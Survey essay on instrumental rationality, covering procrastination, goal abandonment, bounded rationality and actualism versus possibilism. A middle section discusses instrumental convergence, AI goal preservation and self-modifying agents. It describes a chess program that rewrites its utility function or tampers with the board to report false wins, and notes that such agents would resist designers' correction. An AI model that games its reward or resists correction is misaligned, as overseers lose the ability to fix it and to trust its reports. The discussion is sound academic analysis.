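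To support this, Tenenbaum considers a case with only one offer. Suppose a bad back already causes the man as much pain as a certain setting on the dial, and researchers offer him $100,000 to test a cosmetic that will increase the pain by an amount he can't feel. It would be very strange to call him irrational for accepting. But if decision theory requires him to stop at that setting in the series because the next increase isn't worth the money, it should also require him to refuse the single offer. Tenenbaum can treat the cases differently because only the series threatens the man's goal of living with little pain.

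Tenenbaum thinks that settling for less than the best is right even for an ideal agent, not only for people with limited time and computing power, because there is no best combination of radio and cake. In a post for The Brains Blog's *Rational Powers in Action II*, he describes daydreaming all the way to work on the subway. At any moment he could have marked a paper or moved to a slightly better seat. According to decision theory, he fell short of the ideal whenever one of these options had more utility, but he thinks he was travelling to work and did so perfectly rationally.

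### Objections from Brunero and Haase

Brunero (2023), in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, objects that Tenenbaum's theory applies too late, because it covers only people who are already pursuing an end. Suppose a man decides to swim in a race tomorrow and knows that registration is about to close, but doesn't intend to register. He is incoherent in the same way as Ines, but he has only made up his mind and hasn't started to act. Tenenbaum can say that the action has begun with a gap, just as someone might begin baking by listening to the radio for a few minutes. Brunero doubts that this works if the man never takes any step towards swimming, because there is then no action for the gap to be part of.

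Tenenbaum replies that the man has already taken a step if he has turned down a party because of the race. If he has done nothing because of it, Tenenbaum isn't sure that he is irrational in a practical way, and suggests that the conflict may be among his beliefs, as Wallace thinks. This is a serious drawback of leaving intentions out of the theory, because someone who decides on Thursday night to run, and knowingly lets registration close on Friday, seems to fail in the same way as someone who has also booked a hotel. Brunero proposes that instrumental reasoning can start from intentions for the future as well as from actions. This would cover both people and change little else.

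Brunero also denies that rational people always pursue some means they know to be sufficient. Patty, who chairs a philosophy department, wants the dean to let her hire a logician. She knows that blackmail would work but refuses to use it. She lobbies the dean's advisers and writes a detailed request, without knowing whether this will be enough. She seems entirely rational. Tenenbaum replies that her end is to try to get permission to hire, and that lobbying is sufficient for trying.

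Brunero thinks this answer excuses too much. In a second version of the case, Patty could get the post by collecting some papers from Mathematics Hall, but she refuses because she has a phobia of the building. She lobbies the dean's advisers instead. Here too she is trying to get the post, but she does seem irrational.

According to Tenenbaum, whether someone is irrational when a phobia keeps her from visiting a building depends on what the phobia does to her. If it takes away her control, she may be neither rational nor irrational. If it makes her believe that the building is dangerous, the fault is in her belief. If it makes the visit so unpleasant that she adopts the end of avoiding the building, he accepts that she may be instrumentally rational. The version that most threatens his theory is one in which she judges that she ought to go and still doesn't. He admits to misgivings about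 how to deal with such akrasia.

Haase (2023), in *Tenenbaum on instrumental reason and the end of procrastination*, questions whether procrastinators are irrational at all. Putting off a paper can serve a purpose, such as giving the writer time to have ideas, expressing her anger at the deadline, or saving her from seeing how modest the finished paper is. She may also be writing for enjoyment, with no aim of finishing on time. Tenenbaum accepts that some cases may be like this but not that all are, and gives the example of a grant proposal, which nobody would write for pleasure.

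That example doesn't deal with the writer who delays out of anger, since people can be angry about grant deadlines too. But if she still means to submit the proposal and knows she can't while she keeps delaying, she is pursuing two incompatible ends, which Tenenbaum's theory already forbids.

Haase also objects to treating a policy as a long action with gaps. A baker who takes a break has to get back to her eggs, but someone with a policy of breaking up fights needn't look for one when everybody is getting along. Tenenbaum's general reply is that differences between kinds of action matter to him only if they affect what instrumental rationality requires. This difference does seem to affect those requirements, though he could perhaps describe the end as breaking up any fight one comes across, which requires nothing when there are no fights.

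### Judging the series

Chrisoula Andreou agrees with Tenenbaum that the self-torturer's preferences may be perfectly rational and that he must sometimes act against them. But she thinks "acceptable" is too weak a standard for where he stops. People compare options and also place them in categories such as terrible, satisfactory, good or great. In *Choosing Well* (2023), she holds that a series of choices is irrational if it leaves someone in a lower category than he could have reached, barring unexpected developments.

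No single turn of the dial takes the self-torturer from a setting that is clearly good to one that is clearly only satisfactory, but the whole series can take him from great to terrible. By this standard, the series is therefore irrational even though no single turn is. Stopping too soon is also irrational. If 0 would be satisfactory and 20 would be great, he shouldn't settle for 0. If every option were either bad or terrible, a bad one would be rationally acceptable.

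Tenenbaum accepts such categories within a single end, as when someone calls a meal superb. He doubts they apply to a combination of money and pain, because he can't see what would make the combination good or great for the man. It might depend on how strongly the man desires each, but Tenenbaum rejects strength of desire as a standard for instrumental rationality.

Tenenbaum and Andreou also disagree about Larry, who can't rank being a professional footballer against being a stay-at-home father. Larry buys a ball and net for $200, then ten minutes later decides to stay at home instead, which requires a $200 DVD. Tenenbaum thinks Larry isn't irrational unless he changes his mind so often that he ends up short of money. Andreou thinks he has already made a mistake, because he could have had the same life with $200 more. This verdict follows from another principle in *Choosing Well*, which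 says that a choice or series of choices is irrational if it leaves someone with an option that is worse in one respect than another he could have had, and otherwise the same.

Andreou also doubts that an agent can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. Someone who never gets round to her book may be frittering away her life at this very minute, just as a person can be crossing a street before reaching the other side. Tenenbaum replies that the comparison fails. A person who turns back halfway was still crossing the street, but someone who later reforms was not frittering away her life, just as an attacker whose victim survives was not killing him. So while she is watching television instead of working on her book, it isn't yet settled whether she is frittering away her life.

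Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, argues that preferences are enough to solve the puzzle, without Andreou's categories, once we allow ourselves to judge a whole series. Thoma uses a rule that Nicholas Miller introduced in 1980 for tournaments and voting. An option is "covered" if the agent prefers some alternative both to it and to everything it beats. The rule is never to end up with a covered option if one can foresee it.

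Suppose the self-torturer prefers the higher of two settings only when they are less than 300 apart. He then prefers 1,000 to every setting from 701 to 999. But he prefers 400 to all of those and to 1,000, so 400 covers 1,000. Checking the other settings in the same way shows that the rule forbids him to end up at 599 or higher and permits any lower setting. The rule also passes Tenenbaum's single-offer test. If the only options were 598 and 599, nothing would cover 599, so he could choose it and take the money.

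Thoma's ultimate standard is still the agent's desires for particular things, as it was for the flat-hunter. She thinks both preferences and Andreou's categories only summarise those desires and can misrepresent them.

None of these standards specifies the setting where someone must stop or the morning when Ines must run. Erasmus Mayr complains that this leaves people without guidance. In his example, he wants to read *War and Peace* on a beach holiday. Tenenbaum's principle requires him to read often enough, but it also permits him to go swimming at any given moment. Tenenbaum answers that no theory could do better, since a nervous skydiver has to jump soon enough, but naming an exact instant would be arbitrary.

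Tenenbaum adds that someone who expects to keep putting things off should adopt a stricter policy, such as reading ten pages before breakfast. This is close to Bratman's advice, although Tenenbaum derives it from the need to take sufficient means rather than from a separate norm about keeping intentions. If Ines resolves to run every Tuesday, Thursday and Sunday and then lies in on Tuesday, she has broken her policy that day, even though she can still get fit by October.

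## Is it irrational to give up a goal before reaching it?

Ines isn't means-end incoherent if she gives up her marathon goal on the first wet morning, because she no longer has the goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent that abandons any goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal by the time it skips the means.

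In *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper about AI, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He also defended the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. One of these is supposed to be keeping the goals they already have, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self is still working towards it.

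Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, "adopting suitable means to achieve an end", from ends-rationality, "choosing one's ends based on reasons". Someone who thinks murder is wrong may have a reason not to become someone who would commit it, but that is a reason for having one end instead of another. The convergence thesis is meant to cover agents with any ends, including agents that have no reasons for their ends. Its defenders can therefore appeal only to means-rationality, and Southan and colleagues think means-rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

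They claim only that an agent that dropped its goal would not be making a mistake about means. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely and is often rational, and they do not predict that AI systems will drop their goals.

One of their examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to give up this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday, so there seems to be no moment when she failed to pursue it.

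### Two objections

The obvious reply, which Southan and colleagues call the delay objection, is that Ronya made her mistake on Monday, when she set herself up to refuse the cake. She would have been irrational to take a pill on Monday that would stop her from swallowing on Tuesday, even though the cake came later.

Southan and colleagues agree that means-rationality normally forbids an agent to make sure now that it will lack the means to its goal later. But they make an exception when the agent will no longer have the goal. If Ronya took the pill, she would still want to eat the cake but be unable to, whereas if she gives up the goal, she never fails at a goal she still has.

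They also consider a goal-first objection, which holds that people usually want the thing itself, not a good record of achieving whatever they happen to want. On this view, if a woman wants a wall to be blue, a white wall is a failure by the standard of that goal, even if she later gives the goal up. They reply that the white wall may fail by that standard, but the goal is no longer hers once she gives it up, and instrumental rationality only requires her to take the means to goals she has.

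In an online discussion of the paper, Southan compared an altruist, an egoist and an AI system whose final goal is to destroy buildings. The altruist and the egoist may relate to their goals differently from the AI system, but Southan would still want an explanation of why either should protect their goals, and doubts that any such explanation would be convincing.

This seems right about Tuesday, since nobody thinks Ronya has to eat cake on Tuesday because of a goal she had on Monday. But the delay objection is about Monday, when she still had the goal.

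### Marian's button

A critic developed this objection by simplifying another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. The next day she no longer cares about the wall and leaves it half painted.

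According to the timing argument, Marian is never irrational. On the first day she painted, and on the second she had no goal that required painting. The critic answers that she went wrong when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted the wall to be blue then, and keeping that goal was a necessary means of achieving it. Means-end irrationality is the failure to take the necessary means, so she could be irrational on the first day even though she didn't leave the wall unfinished until the second.

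Broome's version of the means-end requirement supports the critic. As *An alternative norm of intention consistency* quotes it, all its conditions concern the same time. When Marian decides about the button, she intends the wall to be blue and believes it will be blue only if she now intends to press the button, so she is incoherent if she doesn't intend to press it. The requirement has no condition about her goals the next day, and no exception for means that consist in keeping a goal.

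Southan and colleagues therefore need an independent reason for their exception. Their reason is that Marian will never fail to achieve a goal that she has at the time of failing. But this would also excuse people who are clearly irrational. Suppose a dying woman wants her savings to go to her sister and knows that this will happen only if she signs a will today, but she leaves it unsigned. When the money goes elsewhere, she is dead and has no goals, so she never fails to achieve a goal she has at the time. Yet she was surely irrational when she left the will unsigned, if she still wanted her sister to have the money and intended to arrange it. If the timing of the failure doesn't excuse her, it's hard to see why it should excuse Marian.

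On the wide reading of the requirement, Marian can still avoid the charge by giving up her goal. If she decides against a blue wall at the same moment as she decides against the button, she is never incoherent. So the timing argument works for an agent that drops its goal at once, but not for one that keeps the goal while knowingly letting it lapse later.

People without such buttons can face the same choice. Suppose Ines is thinking of moving in with friends who despise running. She expects that if she did, she would no longer want to race by September. If she still intends to run the marathon in October, and believes she will run it only if she turns down the room, she can't coherently take the room. She could coherently take it if she first decided that living with her friends was worth more to her than the marathon.

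Whether dropping a goal at once is also sensible by the wider standard depends on how much the agent wants to achieve it. Suppose Marian had no preference between blue and green and picked blue. She loses nothing if she changes her mind before buying the paint. But if she wants a blue wall more than anything else she could do with those two days, and deliberately gives up the plan, she ends up with something she wants less. Several readers of the paper suspected that it treats goals as if they came without desires. One compared this to telling your boss that you have a goal of finishing a report but no desire to finish it. An intention without a desire is possible, as when someone picks between two equally good training plans, but an agent also loses least by dropping a goal of this kind.

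Another possible reply to the timing argument draws on Tenenbaum's idea, which Andreou doubts, that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. A man who takes up a new goal every Monday and sincerely abandons it every Friday might be an example. But since he has abandoned each goal, it isn't clear which end he has served badly over the year. To be irrational, he would need some longer-lasting end, such as accomplishing something, or a separate reason to keep his intentions stable, of the kind Bratman proposes.

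### Two ways of scoring the future

Computer scientists usually describe an agent's goals by a utility function, which can make the case for goal preservation look simple. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020) sets out the argument that an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function will never choose an action it can predict would alter that function, because it would then stop maximising the function it has now.

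This assumes that the agent uses its present utility function to evaluate what happens after the change. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined agents without that assumption. At every step in their model, an agent acts on the world and selects its utility function for the next step. In another version, it selects the rule it will use to choose its actions. The agent can make any change at any time, which deliberately exaggerates what a real system could do.

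Suppose that u₁ is the agent's utility function at the start, u₂ is the one it selects in step 1, and so on. Let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later steps. The agent might score a course of action by the expected value of

u₁(step 1) + γ·u₁(step 2) + γ²·u₁(step 3) + …

or by the expected value of

u₂(step 1) + γ·u₃(step 2) + γ²·u₄(step 3) + …

The first sum uses the agent's present function for every step, while the second uses, for each step, the function the agent will have after taking that step.

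Marian's choice depends on whether she judges it by her present values or by those she will have on the second day. Suppose that if she presses the button, she has an 80 per cent chance of finishing the wall that day. If she doesn't, she will want only to spend the day reading, which she will certainly manage. Count the second day as 1 if it goes as she wants and 0 otherwise. By her present values, pressing is worth 0.8 and not pressing is worth 0, because she doesn't yet care about reading. By the values she will have on the day, pressing is still worth 0.8 but not pressing is worth 1, so she should let the goal go.

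Everitt and colleagues call an agent that uses the second sum hedonistic. They prove that it can get the highest possible score by selecting a function that gives every outcome a utility of 1. If γ is 0.9, for example, the whole future is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10, whatever the agent does. An agent that uses its present function may still fail to protect it if it doesn't foresee how a change would affect its later actions, so they distinguish three types of agent:

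| Agent | Utility function used to score the future | Does it take into account how a change would affect its later actions? | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at each step | The result is the same either way | Seeks changes that make everything count as a success |
| Ignorant | Its present one | No | Indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident |
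| Realistic | Its present one | Yes | Avoids changes that would make it act worse by its present function |

A chess program illustrates the difference between hedonistic and realistic agents. The program earns rewards for legal moves and for winning, but a bug lets it type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic program would use the command and then have no reason to play well. A realistic program would predict that its later self would play worse chess, so it would leave its utility function unchanged.

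Bill Hibbard had already proved that an agent of the realistic type has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues prove the stronger result that a realistic agent will make only harmless changes to itself, such as rewriting its code to run faster, whichever optimal policy it starts with. But the theorem doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the board so that the board reports wins that never happened, since this would change what the program observes and not its utility function.

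The theorems show that an agent that maximises utility will not necessarily preserve its goals. It must also foresee the effects of changing itself and judge them by its present utility function. The theorems don't show that realistic agents are the rational ones. Everitt and colleagues measure every agent's performance by its original utility function, and they acknowledge that the good performance of realistic agents is therefore "nearly tautological". Measured by its new function, the hedonistic chess program is doing perfectly.

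An agent like that isn't always desirable. If its designers specified the original function badly, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant it to learn better values over time, it will prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning.

Southan and colleagues argue that Marian may give up her goal without breaking a rule. They don't say that she would gain anything by doing so, and their argument doesn't assume that she is hedonistic or looks only at the present step, as some readers thought. An agent that cares only about how many paperclips it makes today has no reason to mind an action that makes just as many today and leaves it wanting cakes tomorrow, but Marian can look as far ahead as she likes. Everitt and colleagues study what agents with certain scoring rules will choose, so their results can't refute the claim that she may give up her goal. They do show that an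 agent that scores the future by its present values can't be relied on to give up its goal, even when doing so breaks no rule. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, finds some bias towards preserving desires even among agents whose desires are chosen at random.

### Choosing for a later self

People face a similar choice whenever they expect their preferences to change. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* explains that choice theorists often model a person as a series of selves, one at each time, who may want different things and must coordinate as separate people do. In this model the present self makes the choice, but that doesn't mean only its values should count, just as signing a family's cheques doesn't entitle someone to ignore what the rest of the family wants.

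Later values clearly matter in some cases. A man of thirty who finds gardening dull, but is sure he will love it at sixty, has a good reason not to sell the garden. But later values shouldn't decide everything. Suppose Ines could take a pill that would make her want only to go on breathing. Nearly all her later wishes would come true, but most people in her place would still refuse the pill.

A realistic agent can treat both cases sensibly, because its present function may include concern for what it will want later. The man keeps the garden if he cares now about being happy at sixty. Ines refuses the pill because, by her present values, a life of contented breathing isn't worth having.

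Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he changes his mind. He assumes that his present ideals should govern what happens after he has lost them. If the timing argument were right, he could have done nothing, let his ideals fade and kept the land without ever being means-irrational.

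The Russian's case also shows that an agent can sometimes achieve a goal without keeping it. Once he has signed, the peasants should get the land whether or not he still wants them to. Marian could also pay a decorator on the first day to finish the wall, and then forget about it. The argument for preserving a goal is strongest when achieving it requires the agent's own later efforts.

Richard Pettigrew proposes, as a compromise, that a person should choose by a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves (*Choosing for Changing Selves*, 2019). Suppose a finished blue wall is worth 10 to Marian now and would be worth 10 to her tomorrow if she kept the goal. A day of reading is worth 2 to her now, but would be worth 15 tomorrow if she lost the goal. If today's and tomorrow's selves have equal weight, pressing the button is worth 10 and not pressing is worth ½ ×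 2 + ½ × 15 = 8.5, so she should press. If tomorrow's self has three-quarters of the weight, not pressing is worth 11.75, so she should give up the goal.

Such a calculation needs a common scale for what Marian wants at different times, which the representation theorems don't provide. She also can't use Pettigrew's method to decide whether to press until she has chosen how much weight to give a self who will exist only if she doesn't press.

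Southan and colleagues and Marian's critic both apply the narrow norm about means, but the former ask whether Marian has the goal when the failure occurs, while the critic asks whether she has it when she chooses. The critic is right about an agent that turns down the only way to keep its goal while it still has that goal. The usual argument for goal preservation instead relies on the wider standard of instrumental rationality, with the agent's whole future judged by its present values.

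## What should an agent do if it cannot be ideally rational?

To judge her whole future by her present values, Ines would have to work out everything each of her options might lead to, which nobody can do. She also can't count on doing what she decides. An ideally rational agent has neither problem, because it thinks without effort and its intentions always follow its judgement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, nobody disputes that real agents have limited speed and memory, but philosophers disagree about how much these limits should shape a theory of rationality. Telling real agents to come as close to the ideal as they can is often bad advice, both for people who are short of time and for people who expect to give in to temptation.

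### Settling for good enough

In 1955 Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, proposed that people with limited information and computing power decide what would be good enough and take the first option they find that meets this standard, rather than looking for the best one. Simon later called this satisficing. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) describes someone booking a hotel room for a conference. She wants a room for less than $150, within five miles of the conference, in a hotel with at least three stars and a continental breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all four conditions.

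This saves time, but it ignores things she cares about. She treats a room at $149 and a room at $1 as equally cheap. She gives no credit for a rewards programme, because she set no condition about one. She will also reject any room without breakfast, even if the saving would buy her the best breakfast in town. So she may turn down an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, and book a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. If someone pointed this out, she would probably change her booking.

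Thorstad still thinks using such shortcuts, which psychologists call heuristics, can be rational. In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)* (2024), a post on The Brains Blog, he notes that they often give fairly accurate answers for little effort, and that nobody can be required to use a method beyond their abilities. Simple rules can also be more accurate than complex ones, because a complex rule may fit accidental features of past cases. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 sophisticated investment methods with dividing money equally among the available assets. None of the 14 did consistently better across seven sets of market data, because they relied on poor estimates from past returns.

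Satisficing is a way of searching, but some philosophers also use "good enough" as the standard for the choice itself. Michael Slote imagined a woman who sells her house for a price she finds satisfactory, although she could get more with no delay or added uncertainty. Slote thought she might do nothing wrong. Thorstad can't see how it would be rational to turn down free money, which she could at least give to charity. He suspects the example seems acceptable only because readers assume that a higher price would make the house harder to sell. Tenenbaum would side with Slote, since he thinks even an ideal agent may settle for less than the best. Thorstad told the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2024) that he would like to work on whether and how it can be rational to fail to maximise what matters.

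### Counting the cost of thought

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after subtracting the utility it loses by thinking. Suppose Ines is choosing between two training plans. Plan A is worth 50 to her. Plan B, which includes hills, is worth 80 if her knees can cope and 30 if they can't, and she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely.

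- If she chooses at once, she should take plan B, which is worth ½ × 80 + ½ × 30 = 55.
- If she finds out about her knees first, she will take plan B if they can cope and plan A if they can't. This is worth ½ × 80 + ½ × 50 = 65.

Finding out is therefore worth 10. She should do it if it costs her less than 10, and otherwise choose plan B straight away.

More thought is valuable only if it might change her choice. If plan A were worth 25, she would take plan B whatever she learned about her knees, so finding out would be worthless. Thinking is also worth less if it may give the wrong answer. Suppose an afternoon of reading about knee injuries would give her the right answer only four times in five. If the reading suggested that her knees could cope, plan B would be worth 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70. If it suggested that they couldn't, plan B would be worth 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40, so she would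 take plan A for 50. The average is 60, which is 5 more than she would expect without the reading, so the reading is worth 5.

These figures apply if Ines maximises expected utility. If she instead had Buchak's risk function r(p) = p², plan B would be worth 30 + 0.25 × 50 = 42.5, so without further information she would choose plan A, which is worth 50. Finding out first would be worth 50 + 0.25 × 30 = 57.5, so she should give up no more than 7.5 to find out.

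### How hard is exact planning?

For some problems, finding the best option would take more time or memory than any agent could have. Computer scientists study how the time and memory a problem requires grow with its size. Suppose a plan depends on yes-or-no facts, such as whether Ines has registered and whether she has running shoes. Ten such facts allow 1,024 possible situations, and fifty allow more than a quadrillion. But planning isn't necessarily hard when there are many possible situations, because a clever method might rule out most of them at once.

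In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that it is NP-hard to calculate exact probabilities in networks that represent how uncertain facts depend on one another. An efficient method for this would also provide an efficient method for thousands of other problems in logic, scheduling and routing. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists for these problems, but nobody has proved it. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that even approximating the probabilities to a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard.

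Planning seems to be harder still. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that, in a standard model where actions change yes-or-no facts, deciding whether any plan will reach the goal is as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981, without relying on any unproved assumption, that no efficient method exists for playing chess perfectly on boards of every size.

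An NP-hard problem does not necessarily take exponential time. It may be solvable by a method that is too slow to count as efficient but still much faster than checking every possibility.

Hardness results also concern worst cases, and many everyday plans are easy to work out. Ines needs no special method to see that she must fill in a form before noon on Friday. In The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)*, Thorstad uses chess to ask how much logic a limited agent should know. He points out that the game is logically trivial but computationally intractable, and he thinks that rationality requires knowing some logical consequences but not all of them. It seems fair to criticise an experienced player for missing a checkmate in one move, but not for missing one in forty.

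### The best program for the machine

If no agent can always find the best act, one can ask instead which way of choosing acts would work best for an agent with given limits. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian took this approach in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They start with a particular machine, the environments it will face and a utility function. Each program that the machine can run would lead it to behave in some way in those environments, and so would have an expected utility. The bounded-optimal program is the one whose expected utility is highest:

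best program = the l in L(M) with the greatest V(l, M, E),

where L(M) is the set of programs that machine M can run, and V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on it in environments E. Time spent computing needs no separate charge, because a program that thinks for too long simply gets worse results. An essay on the website Edge makes the point about time with the example of pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where a decision that takes more than a few seconds is of little use.

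Russell and Subramanian illustrated their theory with an automated mail sorter. Suppose that one program reads an address in one second and is right 85 per cent of the time, while another takes five seconds and is right 99 per cent of the time. If each letter moves on after three seconds, the faster program sorts 85 per cent of the mail correctly and the slower program sorts none. On a machine twice as fast, the slower program would finish in two and a half seconds and be the better choice. The designer chooses the program in advance, so the sorter spends no time working out how long to compute.

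Finding the bounded-optimal program may be very hard for the designer too. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker standard. A program meets it if, when given a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do as well as the best program on problems of any complexity.

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) apply similar ideas to people in what they call resource-rational analysis. A researcher specifies the problem a person has to solve, the mental steps the person can take, and the time and effort each step requires. The researcher then works out which strategy gives the best results after deducting for that time and effort, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

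They and their colleagues explain anchoring this way. Suppose someone estimating when George Washington was born starts from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence. Washington was born in 1732, so she starts 44 years too late. If each round of thought halves her error, the first three rounds improve her estimate by 22, 11 and 5.5 years, and a fourth would improve it by 2.75. If a round is worth the effort only when it improves her estimate by at least four years, she should stop after the third, with an estimate of about 1737. Her estimate is still biased towards 1776, but removing the bias would not be worth the effort.

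Researchers can easily produce such explanations if they are free to assume whatever mental demands would fit the behaviour. Testing the explanations requires separate evidence about those demands. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) note that a person who adapts her choices to their context must balance the benefits against both mental effort and time, so researchers studying the effort must separate the two. Even a good explanation of this kind doesn't show that people always use their resources well, and the gym members who put off cancelling for months probably didn't.

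### Deciding how to decide

Good's advice seems to lead to an infinite regress. Suppose you are deciding how much to save for retirement this year. You could pick a figure at once, or first choose a method for working it out. But choosing a method also takes thought, and so does deciding how to choose one. If you had to decide how to make each decision before making it, you would never settle on a figure.

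Thorstad discusses several replies. Barton Lipman and others describe a series of decision problems, each of which adds another level of thinking about thinking, and prove that under certain conditions the series approaches a limit. A rational agent would choose what is best in the limiting problem. Another reply is to prove that, beyond some level, further thought would lead to the same act. Thorstad objects that neither reply fits limited agents, who don't respond to endless chains of decisions.

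Jon Elster suggested stopping at some level and settling for a satisfactory choice. But a person who acts without further thought has no guarantee that her choice will be satisfactory. She may also need to think about what counts as good enough and in what order to look at her options, so satisficing doesn't end the regress.

Thorstad's solution is to judge each level separately. An act or a way of deliberating is rational if no available alternative has higher expected utility. You can therefore save a sensible amount without first proving that you chose your method well. People probably face only the first few levels, and they often choose a method by feel, for instance by noticing that an answer seems shaky. This is a good reply, because an agent can meet a standard without calculating that it has. For example, Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter can run the best program without checking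 that it is the best.

A drawback of Thorstad's solution is that good thinking can produce a bad choice. Simon held that behaviour is "procedurally rational when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation", and most later writers on bounded rationality have agreed. Thorstad tests this view with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They may have been right to trust their quick answer, since checking every quick answer would take too much time. But their belief about the ball is still irrational, and they usually withdraw it once they see the mistake.

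The same distinction applies to a mother who takes out a loan she can't repay. Work, food and bills take up so much of her attention that she has little left for the long-term consequences. Thorstad thinks she may have divided her attention as well as anyone could, even though borrowing was irrational and her family could blame her for it. He argues that when we ask whether it is fair for her to lose her home, we should consider how well she used her attention and not only the loan.

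Thorstad (2024) develops these ideas into a general theory in *Inquiry Under Bounds*. According to his summary on The Brains Blog, *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, an inquiry is rational if it promotes the most expected value given the agent's evidence, and if the agent pursues it for the reasons that make it best. Value here includes health, wealth and knowledge, whether or not they are among the agent's ends.

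In Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, Z Quanbeck objects that this standard is too demanding. By Thorstad's theory, people who read celebrity gossip should probably be finding out how to do the most good instead, so most people are very irrational inquirers. Quanbeck proposes recognising other standards too, including an instrumental one that a person meets if her inquiries help her achieve her goals. Thorstad replies that it may be no easier to work out what such a standard requires, and that some of these standards would also require sacrifices. For example, he could learn more by reading philosophy while brushing his teeth, as Derek Parfit did, but he would rather brush them in peace.

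Quanbeck's objection applies to Thorstad's theory because all value counts in that theory. Only the agent's own ends count under the wider standard of instrumental rationality, so Ines can rationally read gossip if she enjoys it and no other use of the time would serve her ends better.

### When you expect yourself to fail

Ines could think exactly as much as she should and still expect to stay in bed when the time comes. How far should she then plan around her own future failures? Professor Procrastinate has this problem when someone asks him to review a book. Suppose accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting but never writing it is worth 0. If the probability that he writes it after accepting is p, accepting has an expected value of 10p, which is more than 5 only if p is more than 0.5.

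If he is only 10 per cent likely to write it, accepting is worth 1 and he should decline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts him with Professor Dispatch, who is in the same position but is very likely to write the review. If Dispatch is 90 per cent likely to write it, accepting is worth 9. Both professors need to accept to write a review, but accepting is a much better step for Dispatch.

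This calculation treats Procrastinate's future conduct like the weather, as something to predict. But he could write the review if he chose to, and philosophers disagree about whether his unwillingness should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out the two main views:

- Actualism: an agent ought to do whatever would turn out best, given what he would in fact do afterwards.
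- Possibilism: an agent ought to do whatever belongs to the best course of action that he could follow over his life.

Actualists say Procrastinate should decline if he would not write the review after accepting. Possibilists say he should accept, because the best thing he could do is accept and write it.

The main objection to possibilism is that it implies Procrastinate ought to accept the review, even though accepting would bring about the worst outcome. Possibilists reply that he ought to accept and write, but that, given that he won't write, he ought to decline. They respond similarly to a related objection about advice, saying that a friend who knows he won't write the review should tell him to decline, but that this doesn't prove her advice is true. Fred Feldman compares her to someone directing a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depended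 on the child turning right, that person should not tell him to turn right.

Most of the debate is about morality, but Christopher Woodard gives a case that concerns only the agent's own interests. Smith would be best off if he bought a plane ticket and took the flight, but he is afraid of flying and wouldn't board. It is hard to believe that he ought to buy the ticket, since he would only waste his money. Here actualism seems to be the better guide to choosing means.

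Actualism has the opposite fault, because it lets people escape obligations by being unreliable. If Procrastinate were lazier, he would have less reason to accept more work. In an extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, though he could easily kill nobody. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today, which seems to give his wickedness too much weight in determining what he ought to do.

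But possibilism can also be too lenient. Apathetic Andy could play video games or read Peter Singer tonight, and in either case he could give his spare money to charity tomorrow. Both courses are equally good, but he will give the money only if he reads Singer. Possibilists must permit him to play games, because he could do so and still give the money. Actualists can say that he ought to read Singer, because doing so would lead him to give.

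### Kiesewetter's objection

Some versions of actualism imply that Procrastinate has obligations he can't jointly meet. He ought to accept and write the review, because that is the best thing he could do over the whole period. But he also ought to decline, because if he accepted, he wouldn't write it, and that would be worse than declining. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who defend this version, reply in a passage quoted in Philosophy, et cetera's *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) that he can still do everything he ought. If he accepted and wrote the review, it would be true that he would write after accepting, so he would not have been obliged to decline.

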